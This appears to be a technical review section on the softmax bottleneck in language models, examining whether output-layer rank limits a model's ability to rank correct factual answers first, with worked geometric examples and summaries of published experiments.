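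Later designs sought the same benefit with less computation. Kanai and colleagues' sigsoftmax multiplies each exponential by a sigmoid, a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the logarithm of the result is no longer linear in the logit. It adds no parameters. Ganea and colleagues instead passed every logit through an increasing function made of up to a million straight segments, whose slopes the model learned during training. On WikiText-2, a dataset of Wikipedia articles, this reduced perplexity from 65.2 to 64.9 and increased training time from about 120 to 150 seconds per epoch. The mixture of softmaxes had a perplexity of 63.3 but took about 550 seconds per epoch. Direct output connections, which *Explicit Word Density Estimation for Language Modelling* (Andonov, 2019) describes as a generalisation of the mixture, also compute some of the component distributions from earlier layers.

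Sigsoftmax and the learnable functions always increase with the logit, so for a given hidden state and *W* they leave the order of the tokens unchanged. Kanai et al. and Ganea et al. both wanted this property, which means that a token can come first under either layer only if it could come first under softmax with the same vectors. In the three-token example, both layers remove the rank limit, but B still never comes first.

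The mixture of softmaxes doesn't let B rank first either. It can reproduce the second target exactly by averaging the distributions at *h* = 2.185 and *h* = −2.185, but each component gives B a probability of at most one third, so their average does too. A layer can therefore produce many more distributions without changing which tokens can rank first, and greedy answers to factual questions depend on the top token.

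Ganea and colleagues used artificial data to test directly how often a model's most probable token matched the most probable token in the true distribution. They drew 100,000 random distributions and gave each its own free vector, so that no earlier layers could cause errors. They then trained these vectors and a shared *W* with different output layers. The learnable functions beat both softmax and the mixture in most settings, by a wide margin when *d* was small and the vocabulary large, but they still performed poorly in that setting.

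The failures show that wrong top tokens can occur when *d* is small. But the learnable functions' lead cannot come from a greater ability to put the right token first, because softmax with the same learned vectors would have ranked the tokens identically. Training must have found better vectors. The targets were also unlike the distributions that factual questions need. With a vocabulary of 10,000 and the settings used for the main results, a random draw rarely gives any token more than about 3% of the probability. The top token barely stands out from thousands of others, and the model has to fit 100,000 unrelated orderings.

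### Whether higher rank improves predictions

Parthiban, Mao and Inkpen (2021) reran the earlier experiments on Penn Treebank and got puzzling results, which led them to ask in *On the Softmax Bottleneck of Recurrent Language Models* whether models with a higher rank predict better. Sigsoftmax had a rank of 4,979 but a slightly higher perplexity than softmax, while the learnable functions did better than both with a rank of only 580. In these first runs, the learnable functions reduced perplexity by 0.43 rather than the published 1.11, and the mixture reduced it by 1.28 rather than 2.88. Sigsoftmax raised it by 0.06, where the published result was a reduction of 0.40. The researchers attribute part of the difference to a change in the training procedure, which they applied to every model and which also improved the softmax baseline.

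They then trained each model 11 times with different random starting weights. They added a generalised version of sigsoftmax, which has two adjustable settings that allow ranks anywhere from low to nearly full. The averages were:

| Output layer | Rank, Penn Treebank | Perplexity, Penn Treebank | Rank, WikiText-2 | Perplexity, WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 402 | 57.08 | 402 | 64.63 |
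| Sigsoftmax | 5,113 | 57.05 | 6,634 | 64.35 |
| Generalised sigsoftmax | 8,904 | 57.00 | 10,122 | 64.50 |
| Learnable function | 496 | 56.80 | 524 | 64.16 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 9,981 | 54.91 | 15,734 | 61.96 |

Generalised sigsoftmax had 22 times the rank of softmax on Penn Treebank, but its perplexity was not significantly better, so high rank is not sufficient for better predictions. It is not necessary either, because the learnable function barely raised the rank but did significantly better than softmax on both datasets. This advantage did not depend on learning the function. When Parthiban and colleagues froze its initial random slopes, perplexity on Penn Treebank was 56.82, against 56.81 with learned slopes. They suggest that the layer acts as regularisation, which makes a model fit its training data less closely and new text better.

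The mixture of softmaxes is harder to dismiss because it beat softmax by 2.2 points of perplexity on Penn Treebank and 2.7 on WikiText-2. But the two models had different training settings, including the length of the vector from the top LSTM layer, which was 620 in the mixture and 400 in softmax. Parthiban and colleagues therefore gave both models the same batch size and made that vector as long as *d* in each. With a *d* of 280 in both, softmax still did worse, but it also had fewer parameters. Raising its *d* to 340 made the parameter counts nearly equal. After both models were tuned, the mixture had a perplexity of 56.39 and softmax 56.45. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.62), even though softmax's rank was still lower by thousands. The comparison covers only one small dataset, however, and the researchers acknowledge that other settings might favour either model.

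The measured ranks may be misleading. Parthiban and colleagues counted how many singular values, which measure how much each independent pattern contributes to a matrix, they needed to account for 99.9% of the total sum of squares. On Penn Treebank, the count was 52 for softmax and 81 for the mixture, although the mixture's nominal rank was 25 times higher. At 99.999%, the counts were 306 and 6,428. Most of the additional rank thus consists of very faint patterns. These patterns could still be useful, because the sum of squares gives most weight to very improbable tokens, and a faint pattern could decide between two likely ones.

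Parthiban and colleagues found no clear advantage for high rank when they checked likely tokens. Yang and colleagues had shown six contexts in which the mixture of softmaxes listed the true next word among its top five choices and the mixture of contexts did not. Parthiban and colleagues repeated the test with more models and added six contexts they chose and six random ones. In each of Yang and colleagues' six contexts, at least one low-rank model also had the true word in its top five, and the results were similar in the other contexts. In the master's thesis behind the paper, *On the Softmax Bottleneck of Word-Level Recurrent Language Models* (2020), Parthiban concluded that no model had yet become more expressive simply by breaking the bottleneck.

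### No test on recalled facts

None of these experiments measured whether a model answers factual questions correctly. Yang and colleagues reported perplexity and, for a dialogue model, how much its replies overlapped with reference replies. Kanai and colleagues reported perplexity and rank. Parthiban and colleagues also tested whether the models' word vectors agreed with human judgements of which words are similar. The mixture of contexts, whose rank cannot exceed the usual limit, beat the mixture of softmaxes on 8 of the 13 word-similarity benchmarks after training on Penn Treebank and on 12 after training on WikiText-2.

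Perplexity is a poor measure of factual accuracy because it averages over every word in a text, and only a small share of those words complete a fact. An output layer could lower perplexity by predicting common phrases better without getting any more capital cities right.

Later work by Chang and co-authors on pointer networks, which let a model raise the probability of words that appear in its input, comes closest to a factual test. They examined how pointer networks affect the factuality of summaries, meaning their agreement with the document being summarised. The model can copy names from that document, so better summaries would not show that it had become better at expressing facts stored in its weights. A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in the rank of the output layer, then compare both their answers without documents and the accuracy of answer probes on their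 final hidden states.

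## What it takes to put nearly all probability on one token

The rank theorem concerns exact probabilities for the whole vocabulary, but to answer a question with one right answer, a model only needs to give the right token a logit that exceeds every other logit by a wide margin.

If the right token leads every other token by at least *m*, softmax gives it a probability of at least:

$$p \ge \frac{1}{1 + (V-1)\,e^{-m}}$$

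With a *V* of 128,000, somewhat smaller than Qwen3-8B's, a lead of 16.4 over every other logit guarantees the top token 99% of the probability, because ln(99 × 127,999) is about 16.4. Cutting the remaining probability to a tenth adds only 2.3, so a lead of 18.7 guarantees 99.9%. Ordinary text often calls for putting nearly all the probability on one token. Godey and Artzi give the example of "down-to-", where "earth" almost certainly comes next.

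### Two dimensions are enough in principle

Godey and Artzi proved that an output layer with a *d* of 2 or more can rank the most likely token first in every context, however large the vocabulary. It can also give that token its correct probability to any precision. Their Proposition A.4 takes the correct probability, *q*, to be the share of times that the token followed the context in the training text. For any positive ε, however small, some choice of hidden states and rows achieves:

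$$\left| p_t - q_t \right| < \varepsilon$$

Here *t* is the most likely token in the context. The proof places the rows of *W* at different points on a circle of radius 1, so that all rows have the same length but each has its own direction. To favour token *t*, the hidden state points the same way as that token's row, with a length of α:

$$h = \alpha\, w_t, \qquad z_v = \alpha \cos\theta_v$$

θ_v is the angle between the rows of *v* and *t*. The cosine equals 1 only when the angle is zero, so *t* has the highest logit whenever α is above zero. At α = 0 all logits are equal and *t* has a probability of 1/*V*. As α grows, *t*'s lead over every other token grows without limit and its probability approaches 1. The probability of the most likely token always lies between 1/*V* and 1, and *p* changes smoothly with α, so some α comes as close as required. When *d* is larger than 2, the same construction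 works with zeros in the other dimensions.

The same circle works for every context, since only the hidden state has to change. In the example with one dimension and three tokens, B could never come first because its row lay between those of A and C. On a circle no row lies between the others, so each of a million tokens would have a hidden-state direction in which it comes first.

The proposition assumes that the earlier layers can produce whatever hidden state the output layer needs, so it describes only the last layer. It also shows only that suitable rows exist. Training may not find them, and Godey and Artzi mainly argue that the low rank interferes with training.

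### Full rank in probabilities, rank two in logits

The hardest case of this kind is a set of *V* questions in which each token in the vocabulary is the right answer to exactly one question. The correct answer probabilities form a *V*-by-*V* table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The table has rank *V*, the highest possible, so a small *d* seems to rule it out.

A vocabulary of four capitals shows why it does not. Put the rows for Canberra, Ottawa, Lima and Nairobi at the right, top, left and bottom of the circle, and give every hidden state a length of 6. The logits for Australia's capital are then 6, 0, −6 and 0. The other questions have the same four logits in a different order, and the probabilities are:

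| Capital of | Canberra | Ottawa | Lima | Nairobi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 99.5% | 0.25% | 0.0006% | 0.25% |
| Canada | 0.25% | 99.5% | 0.25% | 0.0006% |
| Peru | 0.0006% | 0.25% | 99.5% | 0.25% |
| Kenya | 0.25% | 0.0006% | 0.25% | 99.5% |

The table of logits has rank 2, but this table of probabilities has rank 4, because exponentiation is nonlinear and can turn a low-rank table into a full-rank one. Scaling up the hidden state vectors brings the probabilities as close as desired to ones and zeros, and the same holds with 128,000 rows on the circle.

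The rank theorem still applies to this example. Suppose the target gives 99.5% to the right city and divides the other 0.5% equally among the three wrong ones. The logarithms of that target have rank 4, so the theorem guarantees an error whenever *d* is below 3. Here the model gives two of the wrong cities 0.25% each instead of 0.17%, and the third almost nothing. But this error affects only how the remaining 0.5% is divided, and all four answers are right.

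### How long the hidden state must be

The proof lets α grow without limit, but a real model's final normalization restricts the length of the hidden state. *The Geometry of LLM Logits (an analytical outer bound)* uses this restriction to bound the logits a model can produce. A common form of normalization rescales the hidden state so that the root mean square of its entries is 1, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. If all the gains are 1, a hidden state with 4,096 entries has length √4,096 = 64.

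Each logit scales with the length of the token's row as well as the length of the hidden state, so the product of the two lengths matters. With rows of length 1, the available product is 64.

The circle needs vastly more. If 128,000 rows are equally spaced around it, neighbouring rows are 0.0028 degrees apart, and the right token's lead over each of its two neighbours is:

$$\alpha\left(1 - \cos\frac{2\pi}{V}\right) \approx \frac{2\pi^2}{V^2}\,\alpha \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-9}\,\alpha$$

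For the right token to reach 99%, both neighbours must trail it by ln(198), or about 5.3. The next tokens along the circle trail by four times as much, so they barely affect the probability. The lead over each neighbour is 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ times α, so α must be about 4.4 billion. At that size, adjacent 32-bit floating-point numbers are 512 apart, so rounding would wipe out a lead of 5.3. With an α of 64, the right token would still come first in exact arithmetic, but with a probability of only 0.016%.

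So the construction has no practical value at *d* = 2. But current models have thousands of dimensions, which allows rows to be much further apart. The cosine between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√*d*, or about 0.016 when *d* is 4,096. There are 8.2 billion pairs among 128,000 rows, and the largest cosine should be about 6.3 standard deviations above zero, or about 0.1.

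If the hidden state points along the right token's row, that token's logit is α and no other logit exceeds about 0.1α. Even if every rival reached that maximum, a lead of 16.4 would require only:

$$0.9\,\alpha = 16.4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha \approx 18.2$$

Most of the cosines are close to zero, so the actual requirement is nearer 16.4. Either figure is less than a third of the 64 available. The two arrangements also respond very differently to a larger vocabulary:

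| Vocabulary size | Product needed for 99%, rows on a circle (*d* = 2) | Product needed for 99%, random rows (*d* = 4,096) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 268,000 | 11.5 |
| 128,000 | 4.4 billion | 16.4 |

The requirement grows with the square of *V* on the circle but only with the logarithm of *V* with random rows, where doubling the vocabulary adds about 0.7.

Unlike random rows, the trained rows of tokens with similar uses may be similar. Suppose that 100 city names have rows of length 1, with a cosine of 0.9 between any two. A hidden state pointing straight at Canberra's row would need a length of about 92 to give Canberra 99%, which is over the limit. The hidden state can be much shorter if it points mostly along the part of Canberra's row that the other cities don't share. Each city's row is the sum of a shared part of length 0.95 and its own part of length 0.32. A hidden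 state with 30 units along Canberra's own part and 10 along the shared part has a length of under 32 and gives Canberra just over 99%, provided that the cities' own parts are perpendicular to one another and the other tokens' rows are perpendicular to both parts.

Row length matters too. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) hypothesizes that the rows of language models generally lie near the surface of a small sphere. If its radius were 0.3, a hidden state of length 64 would give a product of 19, only just above the worst-case requirement of 18.2. But training adjusts both the row lengths and the gains, and *d* fixes neither, so a model could make up for short rows with larger gains.

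### Tokens that can never rank first

Proposition A.4 lets the rows be chosen freely, but a trained model has one particular *W*, and some of its tokens could be stuck in the same position as B. The test for this, which Demeter and colleagues proved in 2020 for output layers without added constants, is whether a token's row lies inside the convex hull of the other rows. The convex hull is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are never negative and sum to one. If a row is such an average, its logit is the same average of the other logits, whatever the hidden state:

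$$w_t = \sum_{v \neq t} a_v w_v \quad\Rightarrow\quad z_t = \sum_{v \neq t} a_v z_v \le \max_{v \neq t} z_v$$

If a token's output row is a weighted average of other tokens' rows, its logit is the same weighted average of their logits, so it can never be the single highest. This cannot happen when all the rows have the same length and different directions, because a hidden state pointing along any row gives that row's token the highest logit. In thousands of dimensions, even a token with a much shorter row can usually rank first. Among 128,000 random rows of length 1, the largest cosine with any given direction is typically about 0.07, so a token with a row of length 0.1 would still have the highest logit when the hidden state pointed along its row.

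Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 public models for tokens that no hidden state can rank first. For each token, the search starts with a hidden state equal to the token's own row of the output matrix. If a different token wins, the search reflects the hidden state across the boundary where the two logits are equal, which puts the target ahead of that rival, and tries again. After 2,500 failed attempts, a slower exact method either finds a hidden state that ranks the token first or proves that there is none. They limited each entry of the hidden state to between −100 and 100, because a network cannot produce arbitrarily large values. Their method also handles output layers that add a constant for each token.

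| Models | Number tested | *d* | Models with tokens that never rank first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (BERT, RoBERTa, XLM-RoBERTa, GPT-2) | 7 | 768 or 1,024 | 0 |
| Helsinki translation models | 32 | 512 | 13 |
| FAIR translation models | 4 | 1,024 | 0 |
| Edinburgh translation models | 82 | 500 or 512 | 0 |
| Bergamot translation models | 25 | 256 to 1,024 | 0 |

The language models were easy to check, taking fewer than 1.2 search steps per token on average. In each of the 13 Helsinki models, between one and 184 tokens could never rank first. Nearly all were single characters or odd strings of Unicode symbols. Only two looked like parts of real words. One was "erecti", which came from misspellings and rare medical terms, and the other was a fragment of the Russian word for "preliminary". Both come from unusual ways of splitting words, and the model can write those words with other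 tokens, so Grivas and colleagues did not expect any noticeable effect on translation quality.

A small *d* does not explain why these tokens appeared in only one group of models. The Edinburgh models had about the same *d* as the Helsinki models but no such tokens, and neither did the Bergamot models that had half the *d*. With 10,000 random rows, Grivas and colleagues expected no such tokens once *d* exceeded about 30. Training must therefore have moved the Helsinki rows into an unfavourable arrangement. Chance also affects where rows end up. Three Edinburgh models for translating Chinese into English differed only in their random starting weights, yet the first search failed on 8 tokens in one, 3 in another and 366 in the third. The exact method then found a suitable hidden state for all of these tokens.

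*A mechanistic explanation for SolidGoldMagikarp like tokens*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that all four sizes of GPT-2 have some tokens they can never output under greedy decoding, because no direction of the hidden state gives those tokens' rows the largest dot product. These include some of the odd tokens that GPT-3 and related models struggle to repeat. The post's author has announced corrections. For every token in the GPT-2 model they tested, Grivas and colleagues found a hidden state that ranks it first, which is direct evidence against the claim for that model.

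A token that can rank first may still be hard to predict if only a tiny region of hidden states favours it. The distance from a hidden state along the token's row to the nearest boundary is α√((1 − *c*)/2), where *c* is the cosine with the closest rival. With an α of 64, this is about 0.0016 on the circle, so a tiny error in the hidden state could change the answer. With random rows in 4,096 dimensions, it is about 43, two thirds of the hidden state's length. In his doctoral thesis, *Detecting and Preventing Unargmaxable Outputs in Bottlenecked Neural Networks*, Grivas (2024) measured similar distances in classifiers that assign several labels at once, and regarded a combination of labels as unlikely to be predicted if its region had a radius below 1. He noticed no extremely small regions for single tokens. A vocabulary divides the space of hidden states into at most *V* regions, while the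 number of possible label combinations grows exponentially with the number of labels.

The thesis covers the same 150 language and translation models as the 2022 paper. There seems to be no published check of whether the large models released since then have tokens that can never rank first. Anyone with the weights could run one, and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* describes how to find such tokens from a model's outputs alone. Current models have a much larger *d* than those that Grivas and colleagues tested, which makes such tokens less likely. But the Helsinki models show that the rows of *W* can be arranged in a way that produces them, even when *d* is well above the size at which random rows would avoid them.

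### Names of several tokens

When an answer takes several tokens, the argument applies to each token in turn, because the model computes a new hidden state at every step. The output layer has no row for the whole name "San Salvador" and doesn't need one, as long as it can put nearly all the probability on the right token at each step.

Suppose a tokenizer splits the capitals of El Salvador and Costa Rica into " San" followed by " Salvador" or " José". A model asked for either capital must put nearly all the probability on " San" at the first step. At the second step, the hidden states for the two questions must differ, because one has to favour " Salvador" and the other " José".

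If each of a name's five tokens has a probability of 99%, the whole name has a probability of 95%. For the whole name to reach 99%, each token needs about 99.8%, which raises the required lead from 16.4 to 18.0. With random rows in 4,096 dimensions, the product of lengths would then have to be about 20 in the worst case, still far below 64. A long name is therefore barely harder for the output layer than a short one. But it gives the earlier layers more chances to produce a wrong hidden state, which fits Ruscio and Thompson's finding that most full answers stayed wrong after they forced the right first token.

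### When the model is unsure

A model should put nearly all probability on one token only if its information strongly supports that token. If the information supports Canberra with 60% and Sydney with 40%, giving either 99% would be wrong. Proposition A.4 covers only the 60%. The circle can give Canberra that probability, but the other 40% goes to whichever tokens have neighbouring rows, and these might not be cities. Greedy decoding would still output Canberra, but sampling could produce nonsense.

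With more dimensions, the hidden state can combine the two rows. If they are perpendicular, the hidden state

$$h = a\,w_{\text{Canberra}} + b\,w_{\text{Sydney}}$$

gives Canberra a logit of *a* and Sydney a logit of *b*. Setting *a* to 15.8 and *b* to 15.4 gives them 59% and 40%, and leaves about 1% for the other tokens if their rows are roughly perpendicular to both. The length of this hidden state is only 22, because the two components are at right angles.

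Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, extend this to the *m* most likely tokens. They prove that even a randomly initialised *W* can give all of them accurate probabilities for rather large values of *m*, and support the proof with experiments on random and trained matrices. They also derive an upper limit, imposed by the rank, on how many probabilities any trained *W* can specify. But a model that splits most of its probability between two or three capitals needs only a few accurate probabilities.

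A model with no information about the next token would need a nearly flat distribution. Normalization prevents the model from flattening the distribution by shrinking the hidden state to zero, as in the proof, but in many dimensions the hidden state doesn't have to shrink. If a hidden state of length 64 points in a random direction relative to 128,000 random rows of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions, the logits have a standard deviation of about 1, and the most probable token gets only about 0.04%.

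Ordinary text does contain many contexts where the next token is uncertain. Godey and Artzi measured the entropy of Llama-3.1-8B's next-token distributions on web pages, or how widely the probability is spread. They found a non-negligible number of contexts with entropy above 5, which is as uncertain as an even choice among at least 32 tokens. Many of these contexts have no single right continuation, unlike a question about a capital city.

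A model can answer wrongly because it is uncertain, even when it has enough dimensions. In the Australia example, Sydney had a logit of 18 and Canberra 17. If their rows have length 1 and are perpendicular, moving the hidden state 1.4 units in the direction from Sydney's row to Canberra's swaps the two logits. That is about 2% of the hidden state's length if that length is 64, and it barely changes the logits of tokens with unrelated rows. The output layer could therefore produce the right answer from a hidden state very close to the one it received.

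## Questions with several acceptable next tokens

Some factual questions call for high logits on several tokens at once, rather than a near one-hot output. "Name a country that borders Germany" has nine right answers. The capital of Georgia is Tbilisi if the question is about the country and Atlanta if it is about the US state. When the training text about a fact was sparse or contradictory, the model's best output may divide the probability between two candidates.

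Under greedy decoding, most of these questions only require an acceptable token to rank first at each step. A model listing Germany's neighbours writes one country at a time, so any neighbour it hasn't yet named can come next. If asked for the capital of Georgia, it gives an acceptable answer whether Atlanta or Tbilisi ranks first. The probabilities of several tokens have to be right together only when the model samples, or when someone treats its probabilities as a measure of what it knows.

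### Pairs that cannot lead together

Chang and McCallum make the best case that the output layer fails on such questions. Trained word vectors tend to respect analogies, so that the step from man to king is about the same as the step from woman to queen. If the analogy holds exactly for the rows of *W*, the rows for king and woman have the same sum as the rows for queen and man, and so do the logits:

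$$z_{\text{king}} + z_{\text{woman}} = z_{\text{queen}} + z_{\text{man}}$$

When the embeddings of "king", "woman", "queen" and "man" form a parallelogram, the scores of "king" and "woman" have the same sum as those of "queen" and "man". "King" and "woman" therefore cannot both outrank the other two. In Chang and McCallum's example, a jester wonders whether to bow to the woman or the king first and then decides on one of them. The model should divide its probability between "woman" and "king", but "queen" or "man" must score at least as high as one of them. The model can still rank "king" and "queen" above the other two, because they share an edge of the parallelogram.

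Suppose that the right split is 60% king and 40% woman, and that the hidden state can exclude all other words. The best output under cross-entropy has the same average row as the target, which here means 60% on the male words and 60% on the royal ones:

| | King | Man | Queen | Woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 60% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Best possible output | 36% | 24% | 24% | 16% |

Greedy decoding still picks king, the better of the two answers. Sampling picks a word that should never appear 48% of the time.

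Chang and McCallum point out that adding dimensions would not help while the analogy holds. They regard this as a form of the softmax bottleneck that persists in large models, but it does not fit well with the hypothesis that a small *d* causes the probe–generation gap. Four rows need only three dimensions to avoid lying in a plane, and models have hundreds or thousands. Training put the rows in a plane, so moving them out of it would solve the problem without increasing *d*.

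Real analogies are only approximate. If the sum of the rows for king and woman differs from the sum for queen and man by a small vector ε, the sums of their logits differ by *h* · ε. Chang and McCallum prove that a small ε still rules out a clear lead for some groups of words. In their example, ε is shorter than 0.01 and the hidden state is no longer than 20, so king and woman cannot both have logits of at least 0.3 while queen and man stay below 0.2. But this restriction weakens quickly as ε grows. For king and woman each to be 100 times as probable as either rival, *h* · ε must be about 9.2. A hidden state of length 64 can reach that value if ε has a length of about 0.14, a seventh of the length of a unit-length row.

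To find out whether models can learn such outputs in practice, Chang and McCallum fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on sentences built from templates. In one of them, the speaker has visited Paris and Germany and prefers one of the two, and the sentence breaks off just before naming it. Paris and Germany are at opposite corners, with France and Berlin at the other two. The test sentences used pairs of words that were absent from the training sentences, and the rows of *W* stayed frozen. The comparison included a mixture of softmaxes and Chang and McCallum's own multi-facet softmax, a mixture whose vectors also draw on earlier layers and earlier token positions. These are the perplexities on the validation sentences, which cover all the types of analogy, and on test sentences about the capitals of common countries:

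| Output layer | All types, opposite corners | All types, same edge | Capitals, opposite corners | Capitals, same edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 2.30 | 2.11 | 3.30 | 2.42 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 1.75 | 1.87 | 2.18 | 2.26 |
| Multi-facet softmax | 1.74 | 1.92 | 2.15 | 2.28 |

Softmax did worst where the geometry implies it should. In the Paris example, it assigned probabilities of 89.3% to Paris, 4.5% to France and 3.3% to Germany, while the multi-facet version assigned 54.4% to Paris and 38.9% to Germany.

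But those softmax probabilities also show that the analogy was far from exact. If it had been exact, the probability of Paris times that of Germany would have equaled the probability of France times that of Berlin. Berlin had at most 2.9%, the share left over by the top three words, so the first product was at least 20 times the second. Given that gap, another hidden state could have given Paris and Germany about 41% each and France and Berlin about 9% each. The output layer could therefore have ranked the two right words on top, but the earlier layers did not produce the hidden state needed for that. Chang and McCallum note that a model may fail to learn the best hidden state even where one exists.

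On ordinary text the gains were small. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the perplexity of GPT-2 Small fell from 18.72 with softmax to 18.63 with a mixture of three softmaxes and 18.29 with the multi-facet version. For GPT-2 Medium, the multi-facet version reduced it from 15.89 to 15.64. The improvement was three to five times larger in the most ambiguous 5 to 10% of contexts, which supports the geometric argument. However, a single softmax that used the same earlier layers and positions as the multi-facet version reached 18.50 on GPT-2 Small, beating the mixture with no change to its rank limit. Sigsoftmax, which removes the rank limit, helped GPT-2 Small slightly and made GPT-2 Medium worse. Parthiban and colleagues likewise found that higher rank does not by itself improve predictions in older models.

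Chang and McCallum also tested ProtoQA, a set of commonsense questions with several right answers. One asks what people usually do before leaving for work, and the most common answers are to shower (43%) and to have breakfast (30%). They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on ProtoQA, sampled 150 answers to each question and compared the most frequent ones with people's answers. Relieving the bottleneck made little difference even on these questions. The multi-facet version beat softmax by between 0 and 1.5 percentage points on seven measures, with standard errors of up to 0.8.

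The parallelogram should be a problem for factual questions less often than for the templates, because acceptable answers are usually of the same kind, and two capitals or two countries lie along an edge. An exception could arise if a model were unsure whether a historical figure's guardian was her father or her sister, since those words are at opposite corners, with mother and brother at the other two. Even then, greedy decoding would give the more probable of the two answers, as it does with king and woman.

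### How many tokens can lead together

Random rows in thousands of dimensions almost never form parallelograms. Basri and Jacobs consider a *W* drawn at random from a normal distribution. They show, roughly, that if *m* tokens are chosen at random and *m* is not too large, then with high probability some hidden state gives those tokens equal logits and every other token a lower one. Making that hidden state longer brings the distribution as close as desired to an even split among the *m* tokens. *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, a post about a small trained network, summarises the proof and notes that it makes some simplifying assumptions, although the result holds up in experiments.

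The proof has two steps. Let *W*_S be the *m* rows of the chosen tokens and *t* the list of logits they should have. As long as *m* is smaller than *d*, many hidden states produce exactly those logits, and the shortest is:

$$h = W_S^{\top}\,(W_S W_S^{\top})^{-1}\,t$$

The second step bounds the logits of all the other tokens. The choice of *h* did not depend on their rows, so their logits behave like random numbers with an average of zero.

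A rough estimate of the largest possible *m* follows from this. Suppose that the rows have length 1 and that each chosen token should get a logit of *a*. The rows are nearly perpendicular, so *h* has a length of about *a*√*m*, and the other logits have a standard deviation of *a*√(*m*/*d*). The largest of *V* such numbers is typically about √(2 ln *V*) standard deviations above zero. It stays below *a* if:

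$$m < \frac{d}{2 \ln V}$$

With a *d* of 4,096 and a *V* of 128,000, the limit is about 174 tokens. This is an estimate from the method, not Basri and Jacobs' own bound, though it fits their description of the possible values of *m* as "rather large". In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) found a rule of the same form. With random rows, *d* has to grow in proportion to *m* times the logarithm of *V*/*m*, even if the earlier layers produce only approximately the right hidden state.

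The figure of 174 is for a hidden state with no limit on its length. If its length is at most 64, as in the earlier example of final normalization, and the rows have length 1, only about 20 tokens can share 99% of the probability equally. Doubling the maximum length to 128 raises the number to about 80. Sharing that probability equally among Germany's nine neighbours would take a length of about 43.

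Trained rows make this harder, because the model has to separate the nine neighbours from countries with similar rows. Suppose 200 country names have rows with a cosine of 0.9 between any two, and the parts they do not share are perpendicular. A hidden state of length 64 can then give the nine neighbours about 97% of the probability in total. That is more precision than a factual question needs, since any of the nine would be a right answer. Basri and Jacobs' experiments on trained matrices also support their conclusion.

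Rows designed for the purpose could do much better than random ones. Zucchet and colleagues prove that some *W* allows every possible set of *k* tokens to share the probability evenly, to any precision, provided that:

$$d \ge 2k$$

The proof uses a classical construction, the cyclic polytope. In a small example with tokens numbered 1 to 5 and *d* = 4, token *t* has the row (*t*, *t*², *t*³, *t*⁴). Its logit is then a polynomial in *t* whose coefficients are the entries of the hidden state. The polynomial −(*t* − 2)²(*t* − 4)² selects tokens 2 and 4 because it is zero at 2 and 4 and negative everywhere else. Multiplying it out gives the hidden state (96, −52, 12, −1) and a constant, which can be dropped because it does not affect the probabilities. The five logits are 55, 64, 63, 64 and 55. A hidden state ten times as long makes them 550, 640, 630, 640 and 550, so tokens 2 and 4 get almost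 exactly 50% each. Selecting *k* tokens this way takes a polynomial of degree 2*k*, and hence 2*k* dimensions.

No matrix can do better once the vocabulary is much larger than *d*. Any *d* + 2 rows can be split into two groups that share a weighted average, just as the midpoint between king and woman is also the midpoint between queen and man. The tokens in one group then can't all outrank those in the other. The smaller group has at most *d*/2 + 1 members, so some set of that size or smaller can't lead together. When *d* is 2, the limit is one token, which is why any token on the circle can rank first but two can lead together only if they are neighbours.

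With a *d* of 4,096, the limit for designed rows is 2,048 tokens. Like the circle, this construction is useless in practice, because with a large vocabulary either neighbouring tokens would have nearly identical logits or the rows would have to be enormous. But it shows that the rank limit itself allows far more right answers than factual questions have.

### Whether training finds such hidden states

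Proofs that a suitable hidden state exists do not show that a network can learn to produce it. The post on Bloom filters considers Basri and Jacobs' exact solution implausible for a network to learn, since the model would have to invert a different matrix for every set of tokens. The post's toy network offers a more plausible way to produce such a state.

The network has a single hidden layer and a *d* much smaller than its vocabulary. Its input is a weighted sum of vectors for a randomly chosen set of tokens, and it is trained to divide the probability evenly among them. After training, its weights fell into two clear clusters, which in effect gave each token its own pattern of a few "on" positions. The hidden layer computes which positions are on for at least one chosen token, and each token's logit measures how many of that token's positions are among them. A Bloom filter, a data structure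 that records which items belong to a set, works the same way.

Suppose token A has positions 1, 4 and 7 and token B has positions 2, 4 and 9. When both are acceptable, positions 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9 are on. A and B match completely and get the top logit. A token with positions 1, 2 and 5 misses one position and gets a lower logit. A token with positions 1, 2 and 9 also matches completely, so it gets the top logit by mistake. The trained network rarely made errors of this kind, and when it did, the right tokens still received their share of the probability. The post's author cannot fully explain how the weights work and sees no evidence that large models use the same scheme. Because the network receives the right tokens as input, it shows that a model can learn to express a set of answers, but not that it can recall one.

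Zucchet and colleagues trained small transformers on text generated from the statistics of which word follows each pair of words in TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. The true probabilities were therefore known exactly. They trained one model, with four layers and four million parameters, on 100 million tokens of this text. Among word pairs that appeared equally often, its predictions were worse when more words could follow, and it consistently gave some probability to words that never followed the pair.

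They then varied one feature at a time. A larger *d* improved predictions considerably where many words could follow but hardly changed them where one word was nearly certain. This is close to a direct test of whether more dimensions would help, and it suggests they would do little for questions with one right answer. The experiment used a synthetic language and had no probes, so it does not measure the gap between what probes find and what models answer.

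More parameters or longer training helped in all contexts alike. Ambiguous contexts use up storage in the output layer as well as dimensions. Zucchet and colleagues show that the number of contexts the layer can store is roughly proportional to *d* × *V* / *k*, where *k* is the number of words that can follow each context. A question with nine equally good answers thus takes about nine times as much storage as a question with one. Ambiguous contexts are also noisier to learn from, because the training text shows only one of the possible words at a time. When the researchers trained on the true probabilities instead, ambiguous contexts again benefited most.

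A comparison of OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 13 billion parameters showed the same pattern on real text, with the larger model as a stand-in for the truth. The smaller model's predictions differed more from the larger model's in more ambiguous contexts, even when similar contexts were equally common. This comparison cannot separate the effect of *d* from the effects of the model's other dimensions.

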